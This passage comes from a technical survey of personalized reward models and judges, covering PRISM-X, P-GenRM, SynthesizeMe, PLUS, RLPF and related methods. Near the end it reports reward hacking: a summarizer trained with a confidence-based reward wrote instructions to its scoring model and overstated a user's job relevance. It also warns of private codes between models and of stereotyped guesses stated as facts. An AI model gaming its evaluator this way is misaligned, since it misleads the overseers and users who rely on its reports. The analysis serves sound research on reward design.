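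Even with a full profile, a judge often fails to pick the person's favourite model. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants, who each talked to four models side by side and ranked them. GPT-4o then read the same conversations along with the person's demographics, stated wishes and self-described values. It identified the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. The participants' own numerical ratings matched their first choice 68.8% of the time, which is a rough ceiling for the judge. One reason for the shortfall was that GPT-4o's rankings depended on the order of the conversations, which was random. It ranked the conversation it read first at the top in 33.8% of trials and the one it read last in 15.0%. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, so a current judge may well do better.

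Small average effects can also hide harm to particular groups. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, 2026) had 23 open-weight models rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, with and without a demographic profile. They then compared the spread of each model's ratings with that of real annotators from the profiled group. For the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind normally used as judges, profiles made almost no difference on average. But they moved the ratings closer to those of white annotators and men, and further from those of Black and Asian annotators and women.

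This seems to be because the profiles triggered stereotypes about demographic groups that did not match what those groups actually thought. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but telling the judge that the annotator was Black raised its ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile raised the judge's by 0.039. Asian annotators found emails slightly less polite than average, but an Asian profile made the judge rate them as more polite. None of these tasks involved choosing between AI answers, so the numbers may not apply to reward models, but a reward model could learn the same stereotypes.

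The way a prompt conveys a demographic fact also matters. On one dataset in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), the difference in a model's results between people aged 35 to 54 and those over 55 was 0.009 when the user's message stated the age, and −0.019 when a human-written conversation history conveyed it. Both differences are tiny, but they have opposite signs, so results from a test with one kind of cue may not hold for a system that uses another.

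### How P-GenRM turns choices into a rubric

Facts about a person may be poor evidence of what they want, so an alternative is to use their choices. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) uses a prompted judge that reads a person's past judgements and records of how they reached them. P-GenRM, a trained generative reward model, takes a new question, the candidate answers and three of the person's past choices, each with the answer they preferred and the one they rejected. It can also read any wishes the person has stated. It writes a short persona suited to the question, derives a weighted list of criteria (the rubric), and scores each answer.

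Zhang and colleagues show two rubrics for the same PRISM participant that, unlike a fixed profile, adjust to the question. For a request for music recommendations, helpfulness got 30 of 100 points, factual accuracy 20 and clear writing 15. For a question about whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, accuracy rose to 25, clear writing rose to 20, and a new criterion, philosophical engagement, got 15.

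The second rubric also shows why readable reasoning needs checking. According to the analysis, the person gave more weight to values on ethical topics, but the rubric then assigned only 5 points to values and tone.

Training has three stages:

1. The model imitates worked examples. OpenAI's o3 wrote personas, rubrics and scores from people's choices and stated wishes, and the researchers filtered the results before training on them.
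2. The model practises without seeing the stated wishes, and has to infer them from a few past choices. Another language model marks from 0 to 1 how well the written evaluation covers the person's real wishes, or synthetic ones if necessary. The reward is half this mark, plus 1 if the answer the person chose got the higher score. An evaluation with a coverage mark of 0.8 therefore earns 1.4 if it favours the right answer and 0.4 if it doesn't.
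3. The researchers gradually add harder pairs, and reward only the correct choice.

After imitation alone, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 66.8% on the Chatbot Arena half of PersonalRewardBench and 57.1% on the PRISM half. The second stage raised these scores to 71.1% and 63.8%, and the third to 72.7% and 65.3%. Leaving the coverage mark out of the second stage lowered the scores by about one point, so most of the improvement came from feedback on which answer the person had chosen.

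### Averaging over samples and similar users

P-GenRM can use extra computation when scoring. To prepare for this, the researchers convert the written preference analyses into vectors and cluster them into 50 groups, each with a central vector called a prototype. They then adjust each prototype to help predict the choices of people in its group, and reassign people to the nearest prototype.

To score an answer, the model writes m separate evaluations from the person's own history. It also finds the person's prototype, picks the n most similar users, and evaluates the answer once from each of their histories. The final score is

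s = (1/m) × (sum of the m scores for the user) + (1/n) × (sum of the n scores for similar users).

The similar users' average counts as much as the person's, however many similar users there are. Suppose the evaluations based on the person's own choices average 7.0 for answer A and 6.5 for B, while those for similar users average 5.5 and 6.5. The totals are 12.5 and 13.0, so B wins even though the person's own average favoured A.

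The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The standard errors are about 2 points for Chatbot Arena and mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for PRISM.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no user information | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| LLM judge with demographics | – | 53.0 |
| LLM judge with past choices | 58.5 | 56.2 |
| LLM judge with P-GenRM's instructions | 62.2 | 58.3 |
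| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Scalar model with a SynthesizeMe persona | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, 16 evaluations and 8 similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |

The pooled model beat every prompted judge of the same size. Training on many people's choices worked better than describing one person to an untrained judge. P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, its leads were 2.3 and 2.8 points.

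It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from knowing the user, since P-GenRM also reasons before it scores and the pooled model doesn't. None of the ablations removes the past choices altogether, but the closest test varied their number. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Zhang and colleagues argue that three is the minimum for seeing a consistent pattern, but that doesn't easily explain why accuracy rose eight points with the third choice and not at all with the fourth. Taken at face value, these results mean the pooled model would work better for someone with only one or two recorded choices.

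The extra computation added 3.0 points on average over the two datasets. Most of that gain doesn't require other people's data, since 32 evaluations of the person alone reached 75.6% and 67.7%. Similar users help mainly by reducing computation, as the best setting needed 24 evaluations instead of 32. They are a poor substitute for the person, because eight similar users with no evaluations of the person gave 66.9% and 57.7%, below the pooled model on both datasets. Raising the number of similar users from 8 to 16 gave 72.6% and 64.6%, slightly worse than a single evaluation, perhaps because the additional users were less similar.

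The whole Chatbot Arena test took 14 minutes on eight GPUs with one evaluation per answer and 23 minutes with the best setting. The increase is modest because the model processes the long prompt only once for all evaluations of the same person. The scalar model with a SynthesizeMe persona took 24 minutes, probably because that time includes more than scoring. The paper acknowledges that a model that returns a number directly can be faster.

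The evidence for unseen users is weaker than the headline claim suggests. The researchers had six language models answer questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset built from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Three strong models scored the answers against each asker's criteria, producing a reference ranking of the six models in each of three subject areas. P-GenRM, trained only on PersonalRewardBench, was given three past interactions per user and had to reproduce the rankings. Its average rank correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, and 0.524 for the untrained Llama 8B.

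With six items to rank, the correlation can only change in steps of 0.057. P-GenRM was one step ahead of Qwen3-235B in two subject areas and one step behind in the third, so its net lead across the three is one step. The test is also about which language models answer best across all the users in a subject area, so a reward model could do well on it while ignoring individual users.

### PersRM-R1 and learning from writing samples

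A reward model can use samples of a person's writing, such as emails, when that person has never compared two AI answers. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative reward model that reads as little as one writing sample and scores how well each of two new texts matches it.

The training data come from 45 news writers and 18 people who wrote emails and essays. Each example pairs a writing sample with a matching text and a non-matching one. The matching text is either something else by the same author or a copy of the sample with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The non-matching text comes from another author or from a language model, which writes either something loosely related or an imitation of the author's style. The imitations are the hardest cases because the reward model can't rely on obvious features to tell them apart from the author's writing.

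Qwen2.5-72B then compares each pair with the sample, explains its reasoning and scores both texts. The researchers discard any explanation in which the non-matching text scores higher, and train a smaller model to imitate the rest. They then train the smaller model with reinforcement learning on explanations it writes itself. The reward is +1 when the matching text scores higher, 0 when it doesn't, and −1 when the output is in the wrong format.

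On authors absent from training, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 93.8% for news articles and 94.6% for the other texts, up from 77.6% and 75.8% before training. Neither training stage alone matched these scores. Imitation gave 86.1% and 87.7%, and reinforcement learning gave 83.7% and 84.2%. The model also scored 92.3% on blogs, interviews and chat logs, which were not in its training data. In one case it used a criterion missing from the worked examples. The author had built a whole essay on discrimination around his experience as a male secretary, and the model favoured the text that argued from a personal story in the same way.

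The test is small, with 334 pairs from five authors. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well without this training, at 94.3% on both sets. The training therefore makes a small model nearly as good as a large one, which is useful because a reward model must score many answers. A bigger reservation is that resemblance to someone's writing is only one kind of preference. It matters for drafting their emails, but someone who writes rambling messages may still want concise answers from an assistant.

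*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from people's own writing, but produces a lasting rubric for each person, whereas P-GenRM writes a new one for every question. A model proposes simple criteria from a person's past texts and checks each one against those texts. In the strictest setting, it keeps only the criteria that every text meets. This filter alone would keep useless criteria such as "uses correct grammar", which most people's texts meet. The researchers therefore train the model with reinforcement learning to find criteria that the person's own text satisfies and good AI imitations of it don't. A text's score is the share of the remaining criteria it satisfies.

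### When adding a profile lowers accuracy

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a reward model can infer a user's preferences from their earlier questions. It contains 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different user. LaMP-QA provides a list of criteria for each question, drawn from the user's detailed explanation of what they needed from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them.

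Five annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5, and a final checker reviewed their work. They sent 156 pairs back for rewriting in the first round and 26 in the second. In the final set, average scores for meeting the personal criteria ranged by subject from 4.84 to 4.93 for chosen answers and from 1.44 to 1.49 for rejected ones. The chosen answers were also better in general quality, with helpfulness averaging at least 4.89, compared with at most 4.55 for the rejected ones. The paper nevertheless concludes that the two answers differ only in personal fit. The annotators worked from the criteria and had not asked the questions themselves.

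Writing style also partly predicts the labels. A simple classifier given only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" in each answer identified the chosen answer with 61% to 65% accuracy. The reward models probably don't depend much on such cues, because rewriting all the answers in different words changed the models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

Gemini-3-Flash was the most accurate model without a profile, at 72.4% to 75.9% depending on the subject. It had written the answers, which may have helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.3% to 73.6%. When Gemini-3-Flash received the true criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

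The researchers built each profile by retrieving up to ten of the person's most relevant past questions, with their explanations. Adding this text to the input made off-the-shelf reward models less accurate than they were with no profile. These models had been trained to score a prompt and an answer, without a user's past questions in the input. The researchers then trained a planner, a separate model that reads the profile and the new question and predicts the person's criteria. Giving the reward models these predictions instead of the raw history restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level without a profile. This fits the trade-off described earlier between general profiles and specific criteria, because the planner decides which parts of the history matter for the question.

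The planner still fell well short of the true criteria, and some of that gap may be impossible to close. The criteria come from what the person wrote about this question, and their past questions may not contain that information. The 98% is also nearly guaranteed, because one answer was written to satisfy the criteria and the other to avoid them.

Training reward models with written personas gave mixed results. The researchers trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena data, using personas that a language model had written from each user's questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, adding a persona improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it lowered the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy in all three subjects, for example from 71.2% to 68.6% on lifestyle questions. The 3B Bradley–Terry model without a persona beat every 8B model with one. However,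 this comparison is imperfect because, according to the paper's appendix, the Bradley–Terry version without a persona still received some context about the user.

The paper also claims that its benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model will be in practice. The researchers used six scalar models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and separately to train that model. An LLM judge with the true criteria then assessed the results. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judge's assessments was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. The correlations for the two halves of PersonalRewardBench were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14.

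These correlations are weak, and with only six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The benchmark did identify the best of the six, but the model with the lowest accuracy, internlm2-1.8b, came second in both practical tests. The accuracies also came from models that had not seen a profile, so the comparison is not evidence that better use of a profile leads to better answers.

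## Writing the description from a person's past choices

In the *Personalized RewardBench* tests, off-the-shelf reward models did worse when they were given a person's raw history, and recovered when another model first worked out what the history implied. That step is hard because people rarely give a reason for a choice. Suppose someone asks for a kale salad recipe and picks the answer that is shorter, friendlier and quicker to get to the ingredients. Any of these qualities could be the reason, or the person may have preferred the dressing in that recipe. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution.

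More choices would narrow down the reasons, but most people provide only a few. Suppose a language model proposes 20 reasons that are all wrong, and each agrees with any given choice half the time. After three choices, an average of 2.5 wrong reasons would still fit every choice. After seven, the average would be 0.16. Ryan and colleagues typically had 5 to 15 pairs of answers per person to learn from. Real reasons are also harder to separate than in this example because they overlap. For example, short answers tend to be direct.

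Language models therefore describe the same person in different ways. Ryan and colleagues had ten models write personas for one PRISM participant, User 1118, who had talked about recipes, a television series and organised religion. Llama 8B described someone who puts practicality above detail, while Llama 70B described someone who likes detailed information. Gemini 2.5 Flash described someone who dislikes wordy answers and AI disclaimers, and GPT-4o-mini described someone who wants several perspectives on complex topics. Each persona sounds plausible, but they contradict each other on how much detail this person wants.

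### How SynthesizeMe tests its guesses

SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues propose, has a language model guess the reasons and then checks the guesses against the person's other choices. It trains no weights. Its product is a prompt, made of a persona and some example choices, that a judge reads before comparing two new answers. The method sorts each person's choices by date and uses the earliest 50% for guessing, the next 20% for checking and the last 30% for the final test. It then works as follows:

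1. **Guess reasons.** The language model sees a prompt and two answers from the first group, with no information about the person. It speculates about the person's tastes and predicts the choice. The method keeps the reasoning if the prediction is right and throws it away if not.
2. **Keep the most useful reasons.** The method repeats this ten times on random subsets of the choices. It tests how well each batch of surviving reasons helps to predict the choices in the second group, and keeps the best batch.
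3. **Write the persona.** A single call to the language model turns those reasons and choices into a short description.
4. **Select examples.** With the persona now in the prompt, the method makes ten more attempts to find a set of past choices that helps to predict the second group.
5. **Test.** The judge reads the persona and examples and predicts the last group of choices, which played no part in the earlier steps.

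The check in step 2 is weak for people with short histories. The median Chatbot Arena user in the study has seven pairs, which leaves only one or two for checking. A worthless batch of reasons would pass a one-pair check about half the time. The median PRISM user has 22 pairs, which leaves about four for checking, but many of those come from the same conversation. Even a correct prediction doesn't confirm the reason behind it. For example, a preference for brevity and a preference for a friendly tone would both predict the cook's choice of salad recipe.

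Ryan and colleagues also improved the instructions for writing personas. An automatic optimizer proposed 20 sets of instructions and 20 sets of sample personas, and looked for the combination that most increased a judge's accuracy on a separate group of PRISM users. Some of the instructions it chose were strange. For example, those for Llama 8B tell the model to imagine being a detective on a case of "eerie and surreal events".

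### Choosing which pairs to test on

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on PersonalRewardBench, their filtered set of Chatbot Arena and PRISM users. To keep only questions where taste matters, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove questions with a single right answer, such as sorting a list of numbers, and pairs in which one answer was wrong. GPT-4o-mini made the right decision on 83% of the examples that the researchers had labelled by hand.

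The researchers also dropped PRISM pairs whose ratings were less than 10 points apart. The final benchmark has 1,338 pairs and 89 test users from Chatbot Arena, and 16,705 pairs and 378 test users from PRISM.

The benchmark leaves out pairs on which five AI judges agreed. One of the judges was Llama 3.3 70B, which is also the largest model in the main experiment. The filter therefore removed pairs that this model had got right, which lowers its score when it is given no user information.

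### Personas and examples

The table shows the pairwise accuracy, in per cent, of judges that were not trained on preferences. "Memory" is a running list of facts about the person, modeled on ChatGPT's memory feature. The last two rows use the optimized instructions found with the 70B model.

| What the judge reads | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
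| Nothing about the person | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Demographics | – | – | – | 55.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Memory | 52.3 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Persona | 50.9 | 57.4 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Examples | 53.2 | 55.1 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Persona and examples | 52.5 | 57.9 | 62.0 | 51.5 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| Persona, optimized instructions | 54.8 | 59.2 | – | 52.2 | 55.0 | – |
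| Both, optimized instructions | 54.8 | 61.6 | – | 52.1 | 55.2 | – |

The persona did not improve the 70B judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena. The persona alone lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 53.7%. Examples alone raised it to 62.0%, and adding the persona to them made no difference. The pattern on PRISM was similar, with examples alone doing slightly better than examples and persona together. The persona may still have helped indirectly, because the method uses it when selecting the examples.

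Personas did help the 8B judge on Chatbot Arena, raising its accuracy by 3.7 points with ordinary instructions and 5.5 points with the optimized ones. Adding examples brought the total gain to 7.9 points. Perhaps a large model can work out the pattern from the examples, while a smaller one benefits from having it stated. The 3B results don't fit this explanation, because ordinary personas lowered that judge's accuracy and optimized ones raised it by only half a point. A 3B model may be too weak either to write a good persona or to apply one.

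Most of these differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena extend about 4 points either side of each figure, so the 70B judge's drop to 53.7% could easily be chance. These intervals may be too narrow, because those for trained models tested on the same users extend about 5.5 points, which suggests that the judges' results count every pair twice, once in each order. PRISM is larger and its intervals extend only about 1.25 points, so the 70B judge's gain from examples is clear there. The optimized instructions also gave the 8B judge a small but clear gain on PRISM.

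Ryan and colleagues conclude that a person's history is more useful than their demographics. This was true for the 70B judge, whose accuracy fell slightly with demographics and rose by 3.4 points with examples. The 8B judge gained 1.3 points from demographics and 2.4 from the full SynthesizeMe method. But the 3B judge did better with demographics than with any version of SynthesizeMe. Fine-tuned reward models, with or without a persona, did better than all of these judges.

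Longer histories helped on Chatbot Arena, where the 70B judge gained about 0.8 points for each additional pair, up to 15. PRISM showed no such trend. The researchers suggest this is because PRISM participants had at most six conversations, so a longer history mostly adds choices on the same subjects.

### One model writes and another reads

Different models can use the same text description, which generally isn't possible with a learned vector without retraining. Ryan and colleagues had several models write SynthesizeMe prompts and several others use them, and found that accuracy depended more on which model used a prompt than on which model wrote it. GPT-4o-mini became more accurate on PRISM even with prompts written by Llama 3B, although Llama 3B gained little from its own. A developer could therefore have a cheap model write the prompts and a better one use them, or pay once for a strong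 model to write them and then run a cheap model with them.

SynthesizeMe also worked for other model families. When seven Qwen, GPT and Gemini models each wrote their own prompts, accuracy improved in 12 of 14 cases across two datasets. GPT-4o-mini rose from 56.1% to 58.9% on PRISM, and Qwen3-30B from 60.7% to 63.9% on Chatbot Arena. The exceptions were the two strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Chatbot Arena, where Pro fell from 68.1% to 66.4%. The researchers suspect that Google had trained these models on the public Arena data, but strong models may also have less to gain from the prompts. The prompts all contained examples as well as a persona, so the results don't show that a persona written by one model would work on its own for another.

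### PLUS trains the writer and the reader together

SynthesizeMe leaves unchanged both the model that writes the description and the model that uses it, whereas PLUS, proposed by Nam and colleagues, trains both. A summarizer turns a person's history into a short text, a reward model uses the text to score answers, and both learn from how well the scores predict the person's choices. The idea is that there is no independent standard for a good summary, so a summary should be judged by how much it helps the reward model predict those choices.

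Write c for the person's history and z for the summary that the summarizer, with weights θ, writes from it. The reward model has weights φ. If the person preferred answer y₁ to y₂, the loss for that choice is

L(φ, θ) = −log σ( r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z) ),

and training minimises its average over people, choices and sampled summaries. This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a summary added. The new feature is that the loss depends on the summarizer's weights too, through z.

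The summarizer's reward is the same quantity without the minus sign, which is the log-likelihood of the person's choice. Suppose a cat lover has picked a statement about cats over one about dogs. With a summary that describes the person as liking cats, the cat statement might score 2 points higher than the dog statement, giving a reward of log σ(2) ≈ −0.13. A vague summary that leaves the scores equal gives −0.69, and one that wrongly describes the person as liking dogs and puts the cat statement 2 points lower gives −2.13. Compared with the vague summary, the misleading one lowers the reward by about 1.4, while the accurate one raises it by about 0.6.

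Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. This works for the reward model, where a tiny change in a weight slightly changes the score, but not for the summarizer. A tiny change in one of the summarizer's weights slightly changes the probability of writing "cats" instead of "playful", but the reward model receives only the chosen word, so the calculation can't be carried back to the summarizer's weights. *POPI*, a similar method from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), has the same problem. Both methods use reinforcement learning, which tries out complete summaries, scores them, and makes the words in the better ones more likely.

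The training loop has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of histories, each with a further pair of answers and the person's choice between them.
2. Have the summarizer write a summary of each history.
3. Have the current reward model score both answers with the summary in its input, and use the log-likelihood of the actual choice as the summary's reward.
4. Update the summarizer with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far one update can move the model.
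5. Update the reward model on the same summaries and choices with the ordinary loss, then return to step 1.

Nam and colleagues chose PPO because the reward model changes during training, so a summary that gets a high reward early on may get a low one later. They also penalise the summarizer for diverging too far from the original language model.

### What joint training adds

The main test used UltraFeedback-P-2, whose simulated users prioritize either helpfulness or honesty. The summarizer saw two to four past choices. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of combinations of fixed and trained models. It also includes UltraFeedback-P-4, the version with four user types.

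| Summarizer | Reward model | P-2 | P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fixed | 3B, trained | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 3B, fixed | 3B, trained | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| 3B, trained | 3B, fixed | 42.2 | 53.5 |
| 3B, trained | 0.5B, trained | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| 3B, trained | 3B, trained | 69.9 | 62.5 |
| None (true user type given) | 3B, trained | 69.0 | 73.1 |

With two types of user, joint training raised accuracy by about 10 points over fixed summaries from GPT-4o, even with a much smaller reward model. It also matched a reward model that was given each user's true type. GPT-4o's summaries added little to the 58.8% accuracy of a pooled model of the same size.

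GPT-4o was given a general request for a short summary and no indication that only helpfulness and honesty mattered, so this result doesn't mean it is bad at understanding people. The trained summarizer learned what mattered from thousands of choices. With only two types of user, its summary had to convey just one fact. The task becomes much harder with more types. On P-4, joint training beat GPT-4o's summaries by less than 2 points and fell more than 10 points short of the model given the true type.

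The third row shows that training only the summarizer failed. Accuracies near or below 50% suggest that the fixed reward model could barely judge answers, so its feedback would have been nearly useless. Training a summarizer against a fixed model that is already good at the task might still work.

The summarizer can also learn without rejected answers, which ordinary chat histories don't contain. When it saw only the answers that users had chosen, presented as past conversations, accuracy on P-2 was 68.3%, compared with 69.4% when it also saw the rejected ones. Real chat histories would be less informative, because most of their answers are whatever the assistant produced rather than answers the user chose.

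### A good summary and a bad one

In the cat-and-dog task, half of the simulated users prefer statements about cats and half prefer statements about dogs. The summarizer sees three of a user's past choices. One summary from the trained model describes a user interested in "cat behavior and properties" and not in dogs. This description can be applied to any new pair of statements about the two animals.

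One summary from the untrained model describes a user who "prefers short, factual information" and tends to reject detailed anecdotes. This may well accurately describe the three chosen statements, but the pattern is a coincidence of the examples and doesn't show whether the user prefers cats or dogs. Another summary from the untrained model describes someone who values loyalty and playfulness, which could apply to either animal.

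Even so, most untrained summaries were good enough. They led to 96.2% accuracy, compared with 99.8% after training. The gap was larger when Nam and colleagues tested the models on users who preferred birds or rabbits, which had not appeared in training. Untrained summaries led to 85.8% accuracy for these users and trained ones to 93.7%, but each figure was uncertain by about 10 points because there were only three training runs. If the difference is real, the summarizer had learned to look for the user's favourite animal, not just to write "cats" or "dogs".

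The results were less encouraging with real people. The trained summarizer raised accuracy on new conversations from 61.3% to 62.9% for PRISM participants who had contributed to training, but lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 59.7% for 308 unseen users. With about a thousand test pairs, either difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that training the summarizer helps with new people.

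### Why the training is unstable

The summarizer and the reward model each learn from the other, and both perform poorly early in training. A reward model that can't yet use summaries gives them nearly random rewards, so the summarizer may learn to write useless ones. The reward model then can't learn anything from the summaries and may learn to ignore them. If one model learns much faster than the other, the slower one is always adapting to an outdated version of the faster one.

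Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the results can depend on settings such as the learning rates. They needed a weaker penalty on drift for the pets and PRISM data than elsewhere, and smaller batches for pets. They suggest that it might help to train both models for longer, or to train the reward model on the untrained summarizer's output first so that its early feedback is more informative. A third possibility is to freeze the summarizer after one pass through the data and continue training only the reward model, which then has a stable set of summaries to learn from. They warn that longer training could lead to overfitting.

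### Training against a fixed predictor

The training target stays fixed if the model that reads the descriptions is not trained. *RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) trains a summarizer to describe people from 50 books, films or places they have rated. A frozen language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, reads the summary and predicts the person's next item from four options. The summarizer's reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus for brevity and minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour.

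Predictions from the trained summaries were on average 13.4% more accurate than those from untrained summaries. They were also 12.4% more accurate than predictions from the full list of 50 activities, though the summaries were about a quarter as long. Gemini could already do the task reasonably well, unlike the fixed reward models in the PLUS experiment, so its feedback was informative from the start.

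Wu and colleagues also tested the summaries on tasks and datasets not used in training, where they beat untrained summaries in 16 of 19 cases. For example, a summarizer trained on books raised accuracy on music purchases from 39.7% to 57.3%. A model fine-tuned to directly predict the next item reached 94% on that task but failed completely at the others. The summaries are much less accurate on the original task but useful for many more tasks. However, these are recommendation tasks, and it may be easier to describe someone's taste in films than their taste in AI answers.

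POPI combines parts of the two approaches. It trains the summarizer first and then, optionally, the model that reads the summaries. That model is also the assistant that writes the answers, so POPI has no separate reward model. A summary gets a higher reward when it makes the assistant more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the rejected one. Chen and colleagues show that their loss has two parts, which measure how well the assistant uses the summary and how informative the summary is. These correspond roughly to the reading error and the description error that Pitis and colleagues distinguish.

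### Updating the summary as history arrives

All of these methods write a summary once, from a fixed history. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter summarizer, AlignXplore+, to revise an existing summary when new choices arrive, without rereading the old ones. This saves computation, but the summarizer can't recover anything the old summary left out.

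Training begins with 540,000 worked examples. To make them, a larger model writes several summaries of the same person's history, each meant to predict a different later choice that the model can't see. Summaries that lead to wrong predictions are thrown out, as in SynthesizeMe. The larger model then merges the rest, so the result covers more of the person's interests than a summary aimed at a single choice would.

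Reinforcement learning then trains the summarizer. The reward for a summary is the probability that a fixed reader assigns to the person's actual choice. An early summary's reward also includes a fraction of the average reward of the later summaries built on it. For example, if an early summary's own reward is 0.7, its updated versions average 0.8, and the fraction is one half, its total reward is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1. This is meant to stop the summarizer from leaving out details that will only matter later.

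The paper's formula gives every early summary in a group the same bonus, which cancels out when training subtracts the group's average reward. The bonus can only have an effect if the code gives it just to the summary that the model went on to update. The code presumably does this, because removing the bonus lowered accuracy from 73.7% to 71.0% on a test of updated summaries that used choices between forum posts.

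Across nine tests, AlignXplore+'s summaries of the full history led to an average score of 75.1%, and its summaries written from the first half and then updated with the second led to 73.2%. The same model without the special training scored 72.1% and 71.2%. A single update therefore lowers AlignXplore+'s score by about 2 points, which is most of its advantage over that model's full-history summaries. Real systems would update many times, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know how well the method would work over very long histories.

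The researchers also tested whether a summary of choices in one kind of activity helps predict choices in another. Summaries based on forum choices predicted news clicks with 74.9% accuracy, but summaries based on news clicks predicted forum choices with only 51.1%, which is close to guessing. No dataset followed the same people across both activities, so the researchers combined the histories of different people they had matched by similarity. The 74.9% therefore shows that the summary fits people with similar interests, a weaker result than predicting one person's behaviour in a new setting.

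### Is a tuned summary still true?

All this training rewards sentences only for improving predictions, so a false sentence that helps is rewarded as much as a true one, and a true sentence that changes no scores gets no reward. Words in a summary could also come to mean something different to the reward model than to a human reader. If "concise" happened to appear more often in summaries of users who prefer honest answers, the reward model could learn that "concise" means "honest", which would improve predictions but mislead anyone who read the summary.

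Work at LinkedIn shows another way a summary can go wrong. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to summarize members' profiles and job searches. A larger, frozen model read each summary and predicted whether the member would apply for a particular job. The summarizer's reward depended only on whether the prediction was right in one version, and also on the prediction's confidence in another.

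With the confidence-based reward, the summarizer began to write instructions to the scoring model. One sample summary describes a system administrator as "highly relevant" to whole categories of jobs, with an "extremely high" relevance score, which directs the scorer without giving information about the person. GPT-o1, acting as judge, gave the summaries from this training 84.7% for factual accuracy and 75% for conciseness, compared with 89.5% and 94% for those from a summarizer trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

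The researchers' limits on the reward may have contributed. They capped it at 6 for a confident correct prediction and −4 for a confident wrong one, and half of the training examples were jobs the member had applied for. A summary that always made the scorer certain of a "yes" would therefore average (6 − 4) / 2 = 1, whereas one that left the scorer undecided would earn 0. Overstating the member's suitability for every job thus raised the reward even when it carried no information.

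PLUS is less vulnerable to this trick. Its reward depends on the difference between two answers' scores, so a sentence that raises both equally doesn't increase the reward. The log-likelihood also levels off as the difference grows. Raising the preferred answer's lead from 0 to 2 adds 0.57, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016. Neither feature prevents a private code, because a code word changes the difference between the scores.

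One way to detect a private code is to give the summary to a model that took no part in the training. Wu and colleagues used PaLM-2 S, which predicted the next film with 67.4% accuracy from the trained model's summaries and 57.8% from the untrained model's. Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, which chose the right forum post 69.9% of the time with the trained model's summaries and 52.2% with the untrained model's. In both cases, the words must have had much the same meaning for the new model. Nam and colleagues found that PLUS summaries could also help GPT-4 models. These results are somewhat reassuring, but a false statement in plain English would pass the same test if it led to good predictions.

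Training a summarizer to improve predictions can also make its summaries more accurate. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare summaries from before and after training, and it judged the later ones more factually accurate in 61% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. Before training, the summarizer sometimes credited people with famous films, such as *The Godfather*, that weren't in their history. Training discouraged this because invented films are poor predictors of what someone will watch next. Some invented details and stock phrases remained. Longer summaries led to better predictions but received lower ratings for quality.

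Invented details are more likely to persist when they are good guesses. The trained summarizer listed skills including public speaking and Microsoft Office for a person whose LinkedIn profile gave only their qualifications and a current job in education. Arora and colleagues treat this as a benefit because it fills gaps in sparse profiles. It probably does help predict job applications, since most head teachers can speak in public. But the summary presents a guess based on a stereotype as a fact about the individual, and readers can't tell that it is a guess.

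Instructions tuned for accuracy can also put false statements into a description. Under the optimized SynthesizeMe instructions for Llama 70B, a persona should reflect an appreciation of contemporary approaches, an interest in art and social justice, and a wish to create positive change. These sound like facts about one person that the optimizer turned into general rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's persona for User 1118 includes contemporary approaches, art and positive change, which most likely came from the instructions, since the conversations it describes are about a recipe, a television series and religion.

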